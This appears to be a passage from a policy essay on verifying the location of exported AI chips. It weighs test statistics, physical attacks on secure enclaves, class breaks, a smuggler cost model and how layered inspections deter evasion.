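A test without failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

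A system that failed 1% of the time would have a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials, so after a perfect score we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Tee and Happel's result fits this pattern. Their 480 runs make 240 pairs, and they report a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100% for paired runs. Because their interval is two-sided, the formula uses 2.5% in place of 5%. It gives a maximum failure rate of 1.5%, which matches their lower bound of 98.5%.

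However, the trials have to be a random sample of whatever the claim is about. The 240 pairs came from only 24 chips. For estimating the share of all H200s with fingerprints that are hard to recognise, the sample size is 24, and finding no such chip among them is compatible with a share of up to about 12%. The task also gets harder as the fleet grows, because 24 chips form 276 pairs that might look too similar, while 100,000 chips form about 5 billion. Tee and Happel expect that bigger fleets would need more fingerprints per chip. They also leave open whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and changes of temperature.

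*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also reports a perfect score in telling chips apart by their timing patterns, with all 358 patterns classified correctly. The patterns came from only two chips, which were different products with 170 and 188 processing units. A regulator would need to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model, and the paper relies on earlier research for that.

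This arithmetic does not cover an opponent who chooses the conditions. Suppose a location check fails only on an unusual kind of connection, which one data centre in 100,000 has. A test at 300 randomly chosen data centres would almost certainly produce 300 correct readings, and it would be true to conclude that fewer than 1% of data centres cause a failure. But a smuggler who learned of the weakness could set up that kind of connection on purpose, and the check would then fail every time. More random trials would give a tighter bound on the failure rate, but that bound would still not apply to the smuggler.

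The fingerprinting scheme may have a weakness of this kind. Tee and Happel point out that an owner who found a way to run the program faster could use the saved time to hide a longer distance. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% speed-up would save 29 ms, which corresponds to 2,900 km. Collecting more fingerprints from chips that run the program as supplied would not reveal such a speed-up.

The 2,301 false claims in the Client Presence Verification tests are a milder example. The clients gave false locations, but the evaluation does not describe any attempt to manipulate the delays, a tactic Abdou and colleagues discuss separately. The 1.1% rate is therefore good evidence about people who only lie about their location, but much weaker evidence about people who also interfere with the measurement.

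### Longview's call for a better prototype

In its call, Longview Philanthropy asked for more than a demonstration that ping-based location works. A successful project would set up landmark servers, communicate securely with leading Nvidia GPUs, locate chips to within about 100 to 500 km, and show that the method was feasible at scale across data centres. It would also provide "robust protection against sophisticated spoofing attacks". Longview planned to spend $2 million to $10 million on the whole call, which also covered several other mechanisms.

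An accuracy of 500 km, the looser end of that range, is enough for a landmark in Seoul to rule out Qingdao, but even 100 km is barely enough for a landmark in Gdansk to rule out Kaliningrad.

Developers could show that they had met the first four requirements by running the system and publishing the results. The spoofing requirement is a security claim, so they could not prove it by running the system themselves, but it still affects the design. If a team only had to show that the system works, it could let the server's ordinary processor sign the replies, as the initial prototype apparently did, and every demonstration would succeed. To also prevent spoofing by the owner, the team would need to move the signing onto the GPU or protect the link between the processor and the GPU, and Longview suggested both.

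The rest of the call narrows down the vague term "sophisticated". Longview thought that ordinary companies could be checked without special hardware and that openly hostile states probably could not be stopped, so it focused on the covert opponents in between. It also offered separate funding for people to attack the mechanisms, either to find flaws or to demonstrate credibly that there were none. But failed attacks are only limited evidence that no flaws exist.

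### Why build a prototype that is not secure

Even a prototype that any competent attacker could defeat may be worth building, partly because it exposes problems in fitting the parts together. Having to trust the server's processor is one such problem. Rajaraman and colleagues found another while simulating their 5G design. Under an earlier proposal, PowerCATS, a chip that failed a location check would permanently erase a key it needs to start up. But because delays vary, the team had to accept that about one honest reply in a thousand would arrive too late. Under the erasure rule, a chip checked every hour would therefore disable itself after about six weeks on average. The team replaced erasure with short-lived permits, so a chip that fails a check stops computing only until it passes the next one. The regulator would investigate a chip only if it failed at least nine of its last 1,000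 checks.

A prototype also lets people test attacks. Reviewers can find some flaws in a written protocol, but they need a device to try physical tampering or measure how much time a shortcut saves. Tee and Happel published their code and data, and say that establishing the scheme's security would probably take several rounds of attack and repair.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more formal arrangement. Lucid, which develops verification technology, would build and fix the equipment, while a government-funded institute would direct the attacks. Lucid would not see the test plan in advance, and the results would be published even if they were bad. The targets include detecting when GPUs are moved without authorisation and estimating an H100's computation to within 10% from its power use. Setting these targets in advance makes it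 harder to claim success regardless of the results.

Finally, prototypes can replace guesses about cost with evidence. Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that location checks would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The H100 team used Google's servers as landmarks, which suggests that a regulator could rent many of the landmarks instead of building them. The prototype does not show how many landmarks a regulator would need near difficult borders, and the regulator would have to trust the cloud company about where its servers are.

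A chipmaker might deploy an early design widely before anyone has seriously attacked it, leaving every chip sold by then with a flaw that no update can fix.

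## What a successful attack refutes

A successful attack refutes a security claim if and only if the claim's threat model covers that attack, meaning that the stated opponents could carry it out. If a second claim covers all the same attacks and more, any attack that refutes the first claim also refutes the second, but a successful attack covered only by the second claim leaves the first unrefuted.

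Cheap, easy attacks refute the most claims. If a technician with $100 of equipment can read a chip's signing key, the key is not safe from a shell company or an intelligence agency, because both can hire technicians.

### Five questions about an attack

To find out which claims an attack refutes, it helps to ask:

- What access did it need? Some attacks work over the internet, some need an administrator's account, and some need hands on the machine. A locked server room keeps out a stranger, but not the owner of the room.
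- What did it cost? A published figure may cover only equipment. An opponent also pays for skilled people, failed attempts and any chips ruined along the way.
- Does it work on other units? Some attacks yield one chip's key and have to start again on the next chip. A *class break* is an attack that, once developed, works on every copy of a device at little extra cost.
- Does it leave traces? A broken seal may show that someone opened a server, while the reports signed with its stolen key look perfectly normal. Someone who checks only the reports would miss it.
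- Can anyone repair the flaw? Even when a software update is enough to fix it, the update doesn't return a stolen key, so the people checking signatures have to stop accepting that key.

In March 2026 a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted a key from a machine with an Intel Gemini Lake processor. According to Intel (2026), this kind of work relies on flaws it had already mitigated, some dating back to 2017. Intel also understood that the researcher was testing machines without the latest updates or the recommended write protection. If that is right, the attack refutes the claim that nobody can extract a key from any Gemini Lake machine, but not the same claim about updated, correctly configured machines.

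The second claim would satisfy most users, because they want their machines to be secure and can install the updates. But a smuggler might leave a chip out of date on purpose. A regulator could refuse reports from chips running old software, but an owner who already had the signing key might be able to sign a false version number.

### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that keeps a program and its data private from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the processor's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The environment can also sign a statement that it ran the code the customer asked for.

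GPU attestation partly depends on trusted execution environments in CPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), explains that the GPU's protected mode needs an Intel or AMD processor that has its own trusted execution environment.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's and AMD's latest versions of these environments, along with Nvidia's GPU attestation. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* relays a description of the technology as widely relied on in industry, from "virtually every cloud service" to finance and defence contracting.

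The processor makers did not dispute the result. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) acknowledges that the attack succeeded but says AMD plans no fix, because its threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) refers to a similar statement about two earlier attacks of the same general kind. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* puts the cost of equipment at under $50 for one of those earlier attacks and roughly $1,000 for the other.

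The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the trade-off behind selling a security product that a $50 attack can defeat. Designers gave up resistance to physical attacks to get environments that slow the computer down very little and can protect terabytes of memory. The survey concludes that customers also have to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware.

For many customers this is a reasonable arrangement. A hospital that rents GPUs to run a model on patient records, for example, worries about hackers, other customers on the same server, and an administrator reading the records remotely. It doesn't expect the cloud company to let strangers open the servers. The October attack doesn't break any of the protections the hospital relies on.

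The hospital does need to know that its data is in that company's building. According to Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, this is surprisingly hard to establish, but Google Cloud now offers a registry that helps. A customer looks up the identifier in a machine's attestation to find out whether the machine belongs to Google or could be in "someone's basement".

Even a good data centre leaves some risk. SecurityWeek reported that, for one of the earlier attacks, the researchers thought rogue employees, technicians, law enforcement or someone in the supply chain might get the necessary access. The vendors' reply therefore offers little reassurance to a customer who mainly fears a bribed technician.

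### When the chip's holder is the suspect

An export regulator would rely on the same kind of signed report as the hospital, but the regulator suspects the party that has physical access to the hardware. A vendor that excludes physical attacks promises no protection against the opponent the regulator cares about most. The regulator can't rely on the building's security either, because the suspect runs the building. The vendors' reply is still true, but here they are in effect admitting that the product was not made for this job.

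Google's registry could help a regulator who trusts Google confirm that certain chips are in Google's data centres, but it would do nothing about a shell company that keeps its own servers.

How badly the October finding damages location checks depends on how they work. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that GPU attestation failed because it uses the processors' protected environments as its "trust anchor". This doesn't by itself show that an owner can read the key inside the GPU. The initial H100 prototype trusted the server's ordinary processor. If a developer tried to fix this by putting the relevant software in that processor's trusted execution environment, the attack would apply directly. It would not directly apply to a design in which the GPU signs the reply itself and the server only passes it along, but the GPU's own defences would still need testing. Tee and Happel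 warn that Nvidia did not design its protected mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that an owner could potentially extract the keys.

A regulator could also try to put someone trustworthy in the building, which is the condition that makes the reply work for cloud customers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime for an international agreement in which every AI chip is in a monitored facility. Inspectors initially have continuous physical access, cameras watch the machines, and separate instruments measure power use and network traffic. An owner would then have little private time with the hardware. But an exporter who sells a few servers to a distributor in another country has no such monitoring, and location checks appeal to export officials largely because they could reduce the need for visits.

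### Implementation, design and approach

It is tempting to conclude from one broken device that hardware oversight cannot work. Whether this follows depends on where the flaw is.

A flaw in an *implementation* is specific to a product or its setup, so another build of the same design might not have it. If Intel's account is correct, the Gemini Lake case is an example, since someone left the machine unprotected and a fix already exists.

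Every faithful copy of a design contains the design's flaws. One sign of a design flaw is that it survives into a new generation of products. Intel says that the two earlier attacks of 2025 were specific to its third-generation Xeon server processors. One of the two research teams expected a more advanced version of its attack to work on newer hardware, because nobody had fixed the underlying problem. The October attack then worked on the fourth and fifth generations and the Xeon 6. The processors were working as their designers intended, so better manufacturing would not have helped.

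To show a flaw in the whole approach, critics need an argument that covers every design, including ones that nobody has built. For delay-based location verification, they might try to show that an owner can copy any chip's identity. Extracting a key from one chip model doesn't show this. Tee and Happel, for example, propose a fingerprinting scheme that keeps the timing method but does not rely on a key. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who had learned to fake all the known ones could still face an unfamiliar one in the next challenge.

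Measuring how much computation a chip performs is another approach with several possible designs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes three:

- Designers could scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks a licence separately. This gives redundancy, but leaves every block physically exposed.
- They could put a single supervising processor inside a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure.
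- They could reuse the performance counters that chips already have. This is the cheapest option and, in Ansari's view, the weakest, because engineers made the counters for debugging and software can reach them.

An attack that falsified the counters would be a good reason to reject the third design, but it would not be evidence about whether the enclosure is secure.

Repeated failures are still some evidence about untested designs. If capable teams built ten quite different designs and cheap attacks defeated all ten, it would be reasonable to expect an eleventh to fail too. But this is an inference from a track record, and it is weaker if the ten designs share a component, because a flaw in that component could explain all ten failures.

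The Clipper chip shows how a policy can continue after an attack refutes its first design. The Clinton administration proposed Clipper in 1993 as a voluntary standard for encrypted telephones. The chip would scramble calls, and the government would hold keys in escrow so that investigators with legal authority could listen. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the escrow function. The chip still protected callers from eavesdroppers, but it failed against its own users, whom the escrow function was meant to control.

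The finding made an unpopular policy harder to defend, but how much it contributed to Clipper's failure is unclear. Critics already objected on privacy grounds, and companies doubted that foreigners would buy telephones to which the American government held a key. Few people bought Clipper devices, and by 1996 the administration had effectively given up on the chip. It kept promoting other forms of key escrow, which Blaze's result had not refuted.

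### An attack that does not reach the standards

On 30 November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an attack on some forms of *lattice cryptography*, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. The family includes two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Attestation depends on signatures, so a practical attack on a signature standard would let someone with a large enough quantum computer remotely forge the reports of any chip that used the standard.

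But the attack is not practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, which are also far from feasible. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. (The group consists of 21 cryptographers, mostly at universities.)

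An attack can be a major advance and still be slower than the old ones, because the advance is *asymptotic*: it concerns how the cost grows as the problem gets bigger. Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Let *n* be the size of the problem. Suppose the old attack takes 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps and the new one takes *n*<sup>20 log₂ *n*</sup> steps, which is the same as 2<sup>20(log₂ *n*)²</sup>. Then:

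| *n* | Old attack | New attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>1,280</sup> |
| 1,024 | 2<sup>512</sup> | 2<sup>2,000</sup> |
| 4,096 | 2<sup>2,048</sup> | 2<sup>2,880</sup> |
| 8,192 | 2<sup>4,096</sup> | 2<sup>3,380</sup> |
| 65,536 | 2<sup>32,768</sup> | 2<sup>5,120</sup> |

The new attack has a large advantage when *n* is large, but is hopeless at 256. The real attack's running time has roughly this form, *n*<sup>*O*(log *n*)</sup>, when the number of components in the lattice is fixed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use *n* = 256. Their stronger versions add components instead of increasing *n*, so they never reach the sizes where the new attack would have an advantage.

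The result refutes the belief that the algebraic structure in lattice standards is harmless at every size. This structure makes the standards faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore it and treat a structured lattice as being as hard to break as an unstructured one. The new research shows that for very large *n*, a quantum computer could exploit one common kind of structure. This does not refute the narrower claim that nobody can break ML-KEM at its standard sizes, and Ryan answers "Not yet" when asked whether the result breaks the standards.

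NIST (2026) assessed the findings and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Both NIST and the review group want organisations to keep moving to them, and the group points out that quantum computers far smaller than the new attack requires could break many existing systems. Ryan advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce a mistake more dangerous than the attack.

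The group expects the attack to improve in the near future, and says the key question is whether the improvements will make the standards themselves easier to break. It recommends using the highest security level that an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems in which a scheme can be replaced quickly. Quick replacement may be difficult for AI chips if the signing method is part of the circuitry. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's researchers had also significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that was not in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

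On 2 December, the same week these published results were announced, US officials said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) warns against confusing these discoveries with the published results and notes that the government has not said which systems are affected. Outsiders therefore cannot answer any of the five questions about the private discoveries. NIST's reassurance does not answer them either, because it concerns Anthropic's published results.

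### Narrowing a claim after an attack

People whose mechanism has failed often reply that they never meant to claim so much. In Lakatos's imaginary classroom, one pupil responds to the hollow cube, a counterexample to Euler's rule, by calling it a monster and not a proper solid. Lakatos called this *monster-barring*. Defenders can protect a theorem from any number of counterexamples this way, but only by repeatedly changing what the theorem is about.

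Yet narrowing a claim is often the right thing to do. If an attack shows that a mechanism works only under certain conditions, its backers should add the conditions. Whether this is legitimate or evasive depends mainly on whether they stated the limit beforehand and whether the intended use can live with it:

| | The intended use can live with the limit | The intended use cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
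| Backers stated the limit beforehand | The attack refutes nothing they claimed, and the hospital can keep using its cloud provider. | The reply is honest, but a regulator who suspects the chip's holder needs a different mechanism. |
| Backers add the limit afterwards | Their original claim was false and they should say so, but the narrower one may still be useful. | They are evading the refutation if they go on recommending the mechanism for the same job. |

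The first condition is fairly easy to check when vendors publish their threat models. AMD's reply to the October attack cites a technical paper that lists physical attacks as out of scope. In *TDXRay*, a response to a different finding, AMD again compares the researchers' techniques with its published threat model and concludes that it had already documented and excluded them. A reader can check this against the document.

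Nvidia's position is less clear. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, last updated two months before the October attack, puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. Its examples of basic attacks are of the same general kind as the one the researchers demonstrated, and Nvidia makes the same promise in its separate white paper on the H100. But the GPU's protected mode depends on processors whose makers exclude such attacks, so a customer who read only Nvidia's paper could reasonably have expected more protection than the whole system provided.

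Nvidia could narrow its promise to match those of Intel and AMD, which would be a legitimate correction for cloud customers. Reclassifying the October attack as sophisticated would be less convincing, since the Ars Technica report that Schneier quotes calls it "low-cost, low-complexity". If Nvidia calls every successful attack "sophisticated" afterwards, no attack can refute the promise. A useful limit is set before anyone knows which attacks will work, and it specifies the access, equipment and time that an opponent may have.

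People who depend on a security claim may also not learn of its limits. Nvidia's white paper describes confidential computing as protecting software and data from the "owner/operators of the systems". A legislator might think this means the technology can control a chip's owner, but the threat model covers a much narrower range of actions by the owner. Anyone who proposes the technology for export controls has to restate the limit for that use and change any plans that relied on the broader claim. For example, if officials had intended to replace most inspections with signed location reports, and the reports turn out to be reliable only when nobody has opened the server, they would need to restore some inspections.

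## When a policy can survive a broken mechanism

A single successful attack refutes the claim that nobody can fake a chip's location, but an export policy can still work. It only has to deter most would-be smugglers and either catch the rest or limit them to too few chips to matter. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable.

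### Three tiers of opponent

Ansari sorts opponents by what they can realistically do to a chip:

- *Tier 1* is commercial actors who want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They would mostly look for flaws in software. Current techniques can stop them in principle, for example by making the chip refuse any software that the manufacturer has not signed.
- *Tier 2* is well-resourced private groups in countries that leave them alone. They can buy equipment for physical attacks, but would use it selectively.
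- *Tier 3* is states with laboratories that specialise in taking chips apart. They could probe or even alter the circuits of individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive even for them. Ansari worries more about a compromised supply chain, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture would be in every chip of a production run.

Ansari wants evasion to cost more than compliance for Tiers 1 and 2, and to leave evidence that inspectors can find later for Tier 3. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which cannot stop a government from diverting nuclear material but tries to make sure that somebody notices. Ansari acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Border detectors can pick up radiation from nuclear material, but a smuggled chip gives off no such signal.

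These tiers rank opponents by ability, while the scale of minimally, covertly and openly adversarial opponents also reflects how much they mind getting caught. A state with an excellent laboratory may still want to keep its cheating secret, perhaps because it hopes to buy more chips. Ansari's standard for Tier 3 deters only states that want to keep their cheating secret.

### Tamper evidence backed by inspections

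CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the report that introduced the adversarial scale, proposes to introduce the hardware in stages:

1. In the short term, manufacturers could update the built-in software of exported chips to add a simple operating licence. This would be an extra precaution for sales to places with a high risk of smuggling.
2. Next, they could make chips tamper-evident. CNAS thinks this might be secure enough wherever occasional physical inspections are possible.
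3. Later generations could move towards full tamper-proofing, so that inspections become less necessary.

CNAS estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, CNAS allows another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

Stage 2 makes the engineering easier but requires inspectors, who can check a random sample instead of every server. If an owner has tampered with 5% of its servers and an inspector examines 60 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered server is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. The chance is about the same whether the owner has 2,000 servers or 200,000. This assumes that the inspector can see traces of the tampering and that the owner can't influence which servers are picked.

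*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tamper-proof chips as, in effect, tamper-evident chips that also destroy their own capabilities if someone breaks the enclosure. It rates their feasibility as medium, within one to five years. Such a chip responds to tampering without an inspection, but it would respond the same way if a technician broke the enclosure by accident.

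### When evasion pays

Here is a simple model of a smuggler who only cares about money. Let

- *G* be the gain from each smuggled chip;
- *C* be the cost of defeating the mechanism on each chip;
- *p* be the chance that the authorities detect a given smuggled chip;
- *L* be the penalty for each chip they detect;
- *F* be the fixed cost of developing the attack;
- *N* be the number of chips.

Evasion pays when

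*G* > *C* + *pL* + *F*/*N*.

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose the gain is $20,000 per chip, defeating the mechanism costs $5,000 per chip, the chance of detection is 30%, the penalty is $40,000 and the attack costs $1 million to develop. Before the fixed cost, each chip earns the smuggler

20,000 − 5,000 − 0.3 × 40,000 = $3,000.

At $3,000 per chip, evasion becomes profitable at 334 chips, when the smuggler has recovered the $1 million. A smuggler with 2,400 chips, the number in the reported Malaysian case, would net $6.2 million.

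If the chance of detection rises to 40%, the expected penalty rises to $16,000, and the smuggler expects to lose $1,000 on every chip, however many are involved. The break-even detection rate is 37.5%, so in this example a system that misses 60% of smuggled chips is good enough.

The fixed cost deters only small smugglers, because large ones can spread it over many chips, but a regulator cares most about the large ones. To stop them, the cost per chip and the expected penalty must together exceed the gain.

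On the other hand, large operations may be easier to catch. The model treats each chip separately, but finding one smuggled chip could expose the whole scheme. If each of 334 chips had a 1% chance of giving the scheme away, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99<sup>334</sup>, or over 96%. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on this advantage in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, observing that an opponent who wants to stay hidden has to succeed every time, so random sampling only needs to catch one violation.

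Detection also has to lead to a penalty. An odd reading may come from a smuggler, a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software, and Cankaya warns that opponents who can blame a malfunction have less to fear. If a system flags 60% of smuggled chips, but investigators can prove only half of those cases, then *p* is 30%. Treating every anomaly as cheating would lead to false accusations, which would soon discredit the system.

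### Class breaks

If someone finds a way to defeat the mechanism for $50 per chip and the chance of detection is still 30%, each chip earns the evader $7,950 before the fixed cost, and evasion becomes profitable at 126 chips. A 40% detection rate used to deter everyone, but it no longer does because the break-even detection rate has risen to almost 50%.

A class break is damaging because an attack developed once can be used against every system of the same kind. In *Class Breaks*, Schneier gives the example of door locks. Someone who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but a flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may let an attacker make a card that opens all of them. If the attacker publishes the software, people with no skill can make one too. In the model, publication reduces the fixed cost for everyone else. If a smuggler could buy the finished attack for $10,000,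 evasion would be profitable with as few as two chips.

A class break may also make detection less likely. If the forged location reports look genuine, the authorities will have to rely on whatever other checks they have:

| Case | Cost per chip | Fixed cost | Chance of detection | Evasion pays from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $5,000 | $1 million | 30% | 334 chips |
| Better detection | $5,000 | $1 million | 40% | Never |
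| Class break | $50 | $1 million | 30% | 126 chips |
| Class break with better detection | $50 | $1 million | 40% | 254 chips |
| Class break that also hides the smuggling | $50 | $1 million | 10% | 63 chips |
| Class break for sale | $50 | $10,000 | 30% | 2 chips |

The importance of a laboratory attack therefore depends on how much it would cost to repeat on other chips. Suppose researchers take a chip apart and recover its signing key, and that doing the same to another chip would cost $25,000. This refutes the claim that nobody can extract the key, but the cost exceeds the $20,000 gain, so our smuggler would lose money even if nobody were looking for smuggled chips. Now suppose the researchers instead recover a secret that every chip of that model shares. The first chip costs them just as much and the headlines might be identical, but the thousandth chip costs almost nothing, so the policy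 depends entirely on other ways of catching smugglers.

Designers have some control over which of these happens. If each chip has its own key, stealing one key does not help an attacker with the next chip, although a cheap and repeatable method of stealing keys would still be a class break. CNAS also suggests a security module that stops a chip from running without up-to-date software, which would force owners to install fixes for known flaws. This would limit how long a class break in software lasts, unless the flaw was in the module itself.

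### Combining location checks with other methods

Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways to check where exported chips are, all of which they think the US could implement within about a year:

| Method | What happens | Effectiveness | Access required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document checks | Auditors trace a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Inspectors visit and check serial numbers | High | Invasive |
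| Remote video inspections | Inspectors watch through cameras in the data centre | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Directed video walkthroughs | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them to | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | The owner must send in a particular chip at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location checks | Landmark servers time the chip's signed replies | High | Not invasive |

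Delay-based checks look like the best option because they are the only method rated highly effective that needs no extra access. They also seem cheap, at under $1 million to develop the chip software, plus the annual cost of the landmarks. However, the effectiveness ratings are judgments, and little evidence supports the one for delay-based checks. A high rating also doesn't guarantee that on-site inspections will work. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

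Under a random return request, officials would pick a serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The deadline would make it hard for an owner who had sent the chip to another country to get it back in time. Data centres already remove faulty chips routinely. Operators at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs each year. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a substitute chip with a swapped serial number.

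Combining methods helps because they have different weaknesses. A dummy server with the right label may fool someone who reads serial numbers, but it can't sign a challenge with the real chip's key. Someone with a stolen key may be able to answer challenges from the wrong country, but can't produce the chip when an embassy asks for it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors could use serial numbers for screening, then confirm a chip's identity by switching it on and asking for a signature.

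They would use delay-based checks continuously, video for periodic confirmation, and on-site inspections for risky exports or suspicious readings. They say that the costs to smugglers "compound" when methods are combined, but do not estimate by how much. In the model, suppose location checks detect 30% of smuggled chips and random inspections detect 20%, independently of each other. Together they detect

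1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.

This is above the original break-even point of 37.5%, so the combination deters smugglers even though neither method would do so alone.

But the policy might not survive losing one of them. If a $50 class break made the location checks useless, only the other methods' 20% detection rate would remain, and evasion would become profitable at 84 chips. The policy would survive only if those methods could detect about half of all smuggled chips on their own.

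Those methods must also be independent of the broken one. If inspectors visit only when a location check raises an alarm, a smuggler who forges the reading also avoids inspection. Officials should therefore choose some inspections and return requests at random. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly argues that a state might well steal a key given enough time, but that breaking several parallel systems without setting off any alarm should be much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using tamper-evident security cameras to counter physical attacks on chips in places the inspecting side does not control.

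### Opponents who ignore penalties

An openly hostile state may not care about getting caught. If we remove the penalty from the original example, evasion earns $15,000 per chip before the fixed cost and becomes profitable at 67 chips. The state may also value a chip at far more than its market price, in which case even a $25,000 attack could be worthwhile.

Ansari replies that physical attacks on individual chips don't scale, so even a state that ignores the expense could convert only a limited number. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to class breaks or to backdoors in the supply chain.

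Another reply is that a state that buys through intermediaries needs resellers and managers of shell companies, who may fear penalties even if the state does not. Avellar and Grunewald point out that American export law also covers foreigners who resell the chips. The US can fine them without another government's help, but a criminal case requires extradition, which some countries will refuse.

These replies work better for chips that go through Malaysia or Singapore than for chips sold directly to a hostile state. CNAS wants substantial testing before anyone relies on the mechanisms in more adversarial settings, such as exports of controlled chips to China.

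### Breaks that nobody notices

The *p* in the model is the true chance of detection, which the regulator doesn't know. A smuggler with a good attack may know it better. Cankaya concedes that opponents can rehearse in secret on copies of the equipment and use only the attacks that work reliably. Even when everyone knows an attack exists, a regulator who receives plausible reports can't tell which owners are using it.

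Cankaya replies that the attacker would still have to get through every layer of defence at once, on every attempt. CNAS wants the US government to look for flaws first, starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of current AI chips.

Random physical checks can also reveal a break that nobody understands. Suppose officials pick 300 location reports at random and send someone to check whether each chip is at its reported location. If all 300 are, officials can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the reports were false at the time. The sample can support this conclusion, as laboratory trials cannot, because it includes whatever smugglers are actually doing. The result does not cover methods they adopt later, so officials would have to keep sampling.

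### Checks that are worse than nothing

A broken check that people trust may do more harm than no check. Ansari warns that policies that ignore determined opponents can create a "false sense of security" and delay better alternatives.

In the model, adding location checks can leave officials worse off than relying on inspections alone. Suppose inspections alone detect 60% of smuggled chips. The expected penalty of $24,000 per chip exceeds the $20,000 gain, so smuggling never pays. Officials then introduce location checks, trust them, and cut inspections so far that they detect only 10% of smuggled chips. If smugglers can defeat the location checks for $5,000 per chip without anyone noticing, smuggling 91 or more chips becomes profitable.

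Governments might also allow more exports of chips that have security features. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department promise chip companies better access to foreign markets if they add such features, which could include relaxing the licensing rules for lower-risk customers in China. If the features are later broken, the government can tighten the rules again, but the chips will already be abroad.

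A check can mislead people while working correctly. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's early safeguards relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to use a much broader range of information about each country. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the forum version of Cankaya's paper, raised the same problem for AI, arguing that monitoring known data centres does not help if a government can build others in secret. Cankaya agreed, but treated this as a separate and mainly political problem.

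CNAS proposes guarding against false confidence by introducing the mechanisms gradually and relying on them in more difficult settings only after testing. This helps if officials wait for the results. Most of the harm from a broken check comes from what officials give up in exchange for it, so a check that only supplements existing inspections may waste money but is unlikely to make smuggling easier. However, much of the appeal of location checks is that they could replace inspections. Before cutting any inspections, officials should estimate how many smuggled chips they would still catch if every location report were false.

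## How much it counts that no attack has been found

Officials who rely on location reports will want to know how likely it is that someone can fake them. Failed attacks can't rule out faking, as Herley argued, but they can make a serious flaw less probable. How much less depends on how likely the attackers were to find the flaw if it existed.

*Bayes' rule* is the standard way to calculate this. In words: the odds of a flaw after a failed attack equal the odds beforehand, times the chance that the attack would fail if there were a flaw, divided by the chance that it would fail if there were none. In symbols, let *F* mean that the mechanism has a serious flaw and *N* that a team looked and found nothing. Then

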